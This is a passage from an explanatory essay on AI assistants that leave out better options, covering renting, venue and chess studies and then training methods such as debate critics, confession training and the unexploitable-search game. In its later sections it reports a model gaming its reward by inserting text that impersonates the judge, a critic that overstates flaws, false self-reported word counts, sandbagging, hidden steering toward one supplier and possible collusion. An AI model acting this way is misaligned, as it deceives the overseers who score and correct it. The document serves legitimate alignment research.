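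The rate also overstates how often the models passed over a better flat. Each answer had five picks, and Lo's formula counts a pick as dominated even if the flat that beats it is among the other four. If an assistant recommends both Elm Street and Mill Road, the renter can see that Mill Road is better. Even a correct list of the five cheapest flats could include dominated ones, since the cheapest may also have the shortest commute. For surfacing better options, the more useful figure is how often the best flat appeared anywhere in the answer.

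A flat that is $900 cheaper and closer to work may also be small or dark. The listings showed neither size nor condition, so the models could not have considered them, but a renter might still prefer the dominated flat after a visit. About a third of the synthetic renters said location mattered most, and the test doesn't measure location. That omission probably doesn't explain the result, since the rate was nearly the same for renters who put rent first.

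Dominance is strictly neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign of a mistake, although Lo calls it necessary. Mill Road passed the dominance test but was still the wrong flat for a renter who valued an hour at $20.

The audit tested how models rank a supplied list, not how deployed products search for homes. Lo also deliberately filled the lists with near misses, and the flats came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the market. Neither the 39% nor the $900 is an estimate of what an ordinary renter loses by using an assistant.

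An earlier experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of hidden differences. It showed shopping agents in a mock online shop eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper product about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, the failure rate ranged from 0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71.7% for GPT-4o. The agents made fewer mistakes as the differences grew, so many of these errors would have cost the buyer very little. These models are also old now. The housing audit is more worrying because newer models' choices lost hundreds of dollars a month, but its lists were longer and its flats differed in several ways.

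### Where the list comes from

A renter who asks an assistant to find a flat does not usually supply 120 listings. If the assistant builds the list itself, the program can compare only the options the assistant found.

Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, measured how much of a market assistants leave out. Pitenin compiled a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, Bali, then put 96 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, repeating them over seven days. Across 2,208 answers, the assistants recommended only 689 of the venues. They left out the other 85.6%, including 72.6% of the venues with at least 50 customer ratings.

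These figures measure how many venues the assistant left out, not how much value users lost as a result. Even an ideal assistant would leave out most venues if its answers were short. The questions came from eight kinds of visitor, such as a couple planning a date or a remote worker looking for a quiet café. An assistant that always gave each kind of visitor the same best five venues in each area would name at most 80 venues, leaving out more than 98% of the market.

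Which venues the assistants include matters more. After adjustment for other factors, a venue with its own website had nearly twice the odds of being recommended. Venues with more reviews, listed prices and more mentions on the web also appeared more often. Average star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue appeared, but better-rated venues were more likely to come first within an answer. The study was observational, so adding a website might not help a venue. Still, an excellent café with little written about it could easily be left out of every answer, and the ranking step could not then put it first.

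Pitenin's method builds a fuller list of places by repeatedly dividing the search area. A map service returned at most 20 places per search, so whenever a search hit that limit, the program split the area into four and searched each part. This took 760 requests. A tourist won't do this for one dinner, but a consumer organisation could do it once for thousands of people.

A comparison with a second directory suggested that even this list covered only about half of all food businesses in the broadest sense, though many of those missing were stalls and hotel outlets. Lists also go out of date. The assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, and a dominance test that used an old list would make the same error by reporting a better option that no longer exists. The research company Norly, which sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study.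 Pitenin published the analysis plan before the main data collection and reported results that did not suit the company, but an independent replication would be valuable.

A partial list can still reveal a better option. But if the purchasing manager's program compares Supplier A with 60 firms from a trade directory and finds none better, the manager has learned only that A is undominated among those 60 on the criteria in the table.

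### Decisions that do not fit in a table

Many decisions have no complete list of options. A company that asks an assistant how to enter a new market could combine prices, partners and launch dates in more ways than anyone could list. Other decisions have options that can be listed, but no agreed way to measure them. A hospital can list the candidates for chief surgeon, but it can't measure their judgement in an emergency the way it would measure rent.

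Leaving out whatever is hard to measure can make the test misleading. If a table of suppliers contains only price and delivery time, a supplier whose cartons collapse in damp weather could beat a much better one on both. The manager might trust the comparison too much because it is precise and its figures are correct.

Another difficulty remains even when a computer can calculate the best option exactly. The calculation may assume that the person will make the best possible decisions afterwards. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied this problem in chess. The engine Stockfish looks for the move that leads to the best result if the player then continues perfectly. The researchers instead looked for the move that leads to the best result if the player continues as people of the same strength usually do:

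engine's move = the move a with the highest V\*(position after a)

player-specific move = the move a with the highest V_player(position after a)

V\* is the expected result with perfect play, and V_player is the expected result with a given player's usual mistakes. To estimate V_player, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games by players of different strengths.

The researchers first replaced a single move in simulated games. For weak players, rated 800, the player-specific move did over 2% better than Stockfish's move. For players rated 2400, who make fewer mistakes, the advantage was only about 0.3%.

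Twenty people then played 600 games, each starting just after a move by a person, by Stockfish or by the player-specific method. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the player-specific move than after Stockfish's (p < 0.001). In the strongest group, it made no difference which of the two methods chose the move. The researchers had chosen positions where they predicted an advantage of at least 20%, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. The experiment also did not test whether players would accept such advice, because the recommended move had already been made when each game began.

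The best advice also depends on how much help will follow. As the simulated assistant became able to step in more often, Stockfish's moves eventually did better than the player-specific ones, since the player no longer had to follow them up alone. The player-specific moves kept their advantage for players rated 800 even when the assistant made half of the moves, but for players rated 2400 they kept it only when the assistant made no more than about one move in twenty.

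The same problem could make Supplier B a poor choice. Suppose $60,000 of its $140,000 saving came from a rebate that the firm had to claim every month. If the staff always forgot, B would save only $80,000, and Supplier A would be better. The program should use the saving the firm is likely to achieve, and the manager probably knows more about the staff's habits than the assistant does. But if the assistant will file the claims, the full $140,000 is the right figure.

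### Trying a few passed-over options

When a trial is easy to run and reverse, the principal can try an option and measure the result. This doesn't require a complete list of options or an estimate of how people will behave, because the result already includes the effects of their mistakes.

Online services can do this at very low cost. KuaiRand, a public data set from a short-video service, records an experiment in which the service occasionally replaced one video in a viewer's list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these random videos with the service's normal recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. Average viewing, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.336 for normal recommendations and 0.133 for random ones.

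The difference shows why ordinary records are a poor substitute for a trial. A recommender shows a video mainly to people who are predicted to like it, so the records make the video look more popular than it would be with other viewers. The ranking of video categories was more reliable than their scores. The rankings from the two sets of records had a correlation of 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten categories. The difference also hints at a drawback of random suggestions, most of which will be worse than what the system would have chosen. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time, but a service that made too many would soon annoy people.

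The purchasing manager could give 5% of the firm's orders to a different supplier each quarter. If buying everything from a supplier would cost the firm $20,000 a year more than buying from Supplier A, a three-month trial with 5% of orders would lose $250. Nine such failures would lose $2,250, and a tenth trial that found Supplier B would gain the firm $40,000 a year. Staff time would add to the cost, and suppliers may charge more for small orders, so the manager should also ask for the full-volume price.

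The manager should also choose at random which shipments use the trial supplier's cartons. If the warehouse uses them only for short, easy deliveries, they will seem stronger than they are, just as a video seems more appealing than it is when only its likely fans see it.

Small trials usually reveal large differences but can easily miss small ones. If 3% of Supplier A's cartons break and 2% of the other supplier's do, the firm would need about 3,800 cartons from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A late delivery or a wrong invoice would show up much sooner.

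Some choices can't be fully tried out beforehand. The renter can't live at Mill Road and Park Lane for a month each before signing a year's lease, but can try the commute from each on a weekday morning.

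## Training that makes omission costly

Each technique so far checks a recommendation after the assistant makes it. A developer can also use comparisons during training to encourage the assistant to recommend Supplier B in the first place. The purchasing manager has an afternoon to check one contract, but a developer who checks a few thousand practice contracts can influence millions of later answers that nobody will check.

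### Rewarding the better of two answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge scores one answer at a time, "Supplier A, saving $100,000" will score well, because it meets the request and the judge has nothing to compare it with. If the model instead writes two answers to the same request, and the judge gives the better one 1 and the other 0, an answer that leaves out Supplier B can lose to one that names it.

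How often it loses depends on the judge. Let f be the share of answers that name Supplier B, with the rest naming A, and let p be the probability that the judge prefers B when the two meet. If both answers name the same supplier, each wins half the time. The average rewards are

answer naming B: (1 − f) × p + f × ½

answer naming A: f × (1 − p) + (1 − f) × ½

The difference is p − ½, whatever the value of f. If the judge prefers B 70% of the time, an answer that names B gets 0.2 more reward on average, and training gradually makes such answers more common. At 50%, the average reward is the same either way, and at 40%, training teaches the model to leave B out.

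This threshold is lower than the manager's earlier break-even accuracy of 69.5%, which was high because most forced alternatives were worse than the recommendation. In training, the judge's mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons unless they always favour the same kind of answer. If the judge favours long answers, for example, the model can win by adding Supplier C and padding the answer with three paragraphs about its history.

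The method also needs some answers that name Supplier B. If f is zero, B never appears in a comparison, so the judge cannot reward an answer for naming it. The developer would first have to widen the model's search or show it examples that include such suppliers.

### Adding a critic to the training

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The risk is high in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model acts as judge. Because the judge is cheap to run, it can score millions of answers, and each one gives the model in training another chance to find the judge's errors.

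Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent would make the judge harder to exploit. The training had three roles:

- Alice solves a mathematics problem and writes out her solution.
- Bob reads the solution and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
- A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.

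If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. In the comparison condition, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one extra run that rewarded Alice for matching them and served as a rough upper bound.

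| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems held out from training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that the estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent.

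The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more than the two-point gain. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

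MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.44. If Alice learns to win approval for 69 right answers and 28 wrong ones, her approvals rise from 78 to 97, but the coefficient falls to 0.14.

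When trained with only the judge, Alice used the crude trick of inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When training included a critic, Alice did not develop this habit, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

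Part of the difference may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of their training examples taught Alice to solve problems. This could have delayed the hacking even if Bob's critiques had been useless. A run with the judge alone at the lower rate would help separate the two effects.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the better of two solutions, without a critic. The model hacked this reward faster than the reward for single solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This was a preliminary test, and it used mathematical solutions, which a judge can assess one at a time. The manager can't assess an omission without seeing another answer, so the comparison may help more in purchasing. But the result shows that comparing two answers will not fix a judge that looks at the wrong things.

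In another experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. Training might likewise teach an assistant to name Supplier B despite an instruction to favour a sponsor, if the judge reliably rewarded naming B. The researchers call the experiment a mild test because a prompt is probably easier to override than a learned habit.

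### What the critic learns

In the mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues mentioned earlier, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes approved the solution in the first and condemned it in the second, after the solver could no longer reply.

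Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment had little left to learn on its problem set, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave it room to improve. The two projects' findings about the critic nevertheless agree. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a shorter account of the DeepMind study that accuracy collapsed. They add that even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and called flaws catastrophic.

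In most runs, Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. The manager would therefore learn little from the trained Bob's critiques.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they intend to keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they don't mind if he lies, as long as Alice's answers improve. The manager would receive a better recommendation on average, but no extra evidence about whether it was the best one available.

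Training a critic to be both honest and persuasive proved difficult. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from. A critic could similarly identify Supplier B as the better option and still fail to persuade a manager, although a quotation from B should help more than an argument about algebra.

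To apply this training to passed-over options, a developer would reward Bob for naming a supplier that the judge, after checking its quotation, prefers to Alice's. Alice's safest strategy would then be to name the best supplier she could find. No one seems to have tested this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose tasks without clear right answers as a next step, and suggest measuring success with a stronger judge not used in training. Housing lists like Lo's would allow a more exact test, because a program could calculate how much rent each recommendation forgoes.

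### Confessing in a separate answer

A developer can also leave the reward for the recommendation alone and pay the model separately to admit what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model has answered, a system message, which normally comes from the developer or the company running the assistant, asks for a report with three parts:

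1. The explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed.
2. Whether the answer followed each one.
3. Any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the assistant loses no reward by admitting a fault. Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues (quoted in Willison, 2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the assistant can turn itself in and still keep the reward it gained by cheating.

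In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence, but some of these counts were false. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not kept to the required lengths.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the rate among violations is higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI reports that almost all of these failures came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed.

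Confessions also became more accurate when OpenAI deliberately used a weaker model as the judge of both answers and confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that looked more accurate to the judge while their true accuracy fell, but by the end it confessed to nearly every violation. This is probably because a judge that would miss a false word count can still verify the error once the confession points to the sentence.

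A confession could reveal Supplier B if the model knew about B and had been told to recommend the best supplier. The confession should then say that A was not the best. If the manager had asked only for "a cheaper supplier", A would satisfy the request and the model would have nothing to confess. If the model never found B, it could not name it, though it might admit when listing its uncertainties that it had searched only one directory. If it had wrongly ranked B below A, it would not know that it had made a mistake.

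The judge's mistakes can also weaken the incentive to confess an omission. Suppose the judge notices an unmentioned supplier 1% of the time but rejects a true admission as unfounded 5% of the time. The model then gets a higher expected reward by leaving out supplier B and confessing to a minor formatting error instead. If the model admits the omission and attaches the line from B's price list, the judge might reject the admission only 0.5% of the time, and admitting it would bring the higher expected reward. Developers could strengthen this incentive with practice cases in which they know the model has seen a better option, such as the cheaper flight in the sponsorship experiment.

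OpenAI tested confessions about hacking, scheming, hallucination and violated instructions, but did not report testing confessions about better options the assistant left out. If the company that runs the assistant has a deal with Supplier A, it also has little reason to request a confession or pass one on to the manager.

### Randomising among apparently equal answers

Many requests have several answers that a judge would score equally. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI that chooses among such answers to pursue a hidden aim. The paper's example is the research assistant mentioned earlier, which gives sound advice but systematically omits what its users have overlooked. A purchasing assistant could similarly steer most contracts to one owner by choosing among equally rated suppliers.

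Let R(x, y) be the visible reward, between 0 and 1, for answer y to request x, and let S be a secret reward that the AI would maximise if it could. Training should stop the AI from pursuing S while keeping its average R close to the best it can achieve. Rewarding random variation directly is a poor solution because the AI can vary details that don't matter, for example by rewording every recommendation but still naming Supplier A each time.

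The proposal replaces that reward with a game:

1. Bob chooses a classifier E, a rule that labels some answers "evil", and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If E does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If E does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can give an answer that scores about as well and that E does not label evil.

Suppose five suppliers have the same visible reward. If Alice always names A, Bob can choose a rule that labels only A evil, offer one of the other four, and win every time. If Alice picks among the five with equal probability, Bob does best by labelling four suppliers evil and offering the fifth, which wins four times in five. If she names one supplier less often than the others, he can leave that one unlabelled and win more often. With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose with equal probability among all the top-scoring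 answers, and for Bob to choose with equal probability among the rules that label all but one of them evil.

To argue that random choice leads to safety, the researchers add the symmetric-solutions assumption, that every bad answer has a good one nearby with similar visible reward. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good. As stated, the assumption does not guarantee this, because several bad answers may share the same good neighbour. For example, a sound plan with three places where a flaw could go has seven flawed versions, so choosing evenly among the eight would give a sound plan only one time in eight. The conclusion holds if each bad answer has its own good neighbour.

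In practice, Bob could write his rules as short prompts. An answer would count as evil if a language model assigned it a lower probability with Bob's prompt than without it. "Choose a supplier outside the Acme group" is short enough to serve as a rule, but an arbitrary rewording has no short description, so Alice would have to vary the substance of her answers. The researchers acknowledge a new risk that Alice and Bob might collude if they share a hidden aim.

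The game limits favouritism but recovers little of the forgone value. Suppose each of 500 contracts has five suppliers with the same visible reward, one of which would save $40,000 a year more than the other four. An assistant that always picks an inferior supplier forgoes $20 million a year. One that chooses at random picks the best supplier in about 100 contracts and still forgoes $16 million, and the manager doesn't learn which contracts those were. If the judge could tell which supplier was better, the visible reward would already favour it and the developer would not need the game to recover the savings.

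### Objections to the game

A commenter on *Unexploitable search* objected that the research example is ordinary sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). If people can recognise the overlooked issue once they read about it, a judge comparing two pieces of advice will prefer the one that mentions it. Rewarding the better of two answers, as described at the start of this section, would then be enough to discourage the omission.

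One of the researchers replied that this reward might miss harm when an AI can easily find a harmful answer but the argument that would reveal the harm is hard to find, or when the AI spreads the harm over many steps that each look harmless. The commenter agreed that such cases could exist but maintained that the example wasn't one. That seems right, and the same seems true of Supplier B, whose advantage is obvious from its quotation. Favouritism across 500 contracts is closer to the second case, because a judge who compares two answers about one contract can't see the pattern.

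A more serious objection is that the game might make a good assistant worse. Suppose Alice always gives sound advice. Bob can choose a rule that labels sound advice evil, then win with unsound advice that scores just as well. If his only options are to label sound answers evil or to label unsound answers evil, Alice's best defence is to give unsound advice half the time. The commenter saw no way to reduce that share to almost none and concluded that the proposal fails.

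The researcher replied that Bob would usually prefer narrower rules, most of them unrelated to safety, and that an answer serving many harmful aims at once would probably score badly. The researcher also distinguished three goals. The easiest is to stop Alice from giving the same few answers every time. A harder one is to stop her from serving the same hidden aim across many requests. The hardest is to make harmful answers rare altogether, and here the researcher largely conceded the objection, doubting that the necessary assumption would hold for hidden flaws in code. Even the easiest goal would help somewhat with surfacing better options, since Alice would occasionally have to mention an experiment she would otherwise leave out.

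The commenter preferred to keep the AI close to human behaviour. People would continue partly finished AI answers as well and as safely as they could, and a second model would learn to imitate them. Training would then penalise the AI for departing from the imitator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / h(y))

Here π(y) is the AI's probability of continuing with y, and h(y) is the imitator's. If human buyers would name Supplier A 30% of the time and the AI always names it, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. The divergence is zero if the AI matches the buyers' choices exactly. Training would therefore penalize an assistant that steered every contract to one owner, even if the judge saw nothing wrong with any single contract.

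The researcher worried that this would limit the AI to human ability and require a steady supply of new human work, which might not be practical for very capable research systems. Neither side had results from a direct comparison, and no test of the game seems to have appeared since. The researcher did describe a test that would be persuasive. It would train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and measure how quickly the flaws return to their normal rate.

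Staying close to human behaviour also makes better options harder to surface. If human buyers never read price lists in Portuguese, they will almost never name a supplier that publishes its prices only in that language. An assistant that found Supplier B in such a list would receive a large penalty for recommending it, which only a larger reward for the extra $40,000 would outweigh.
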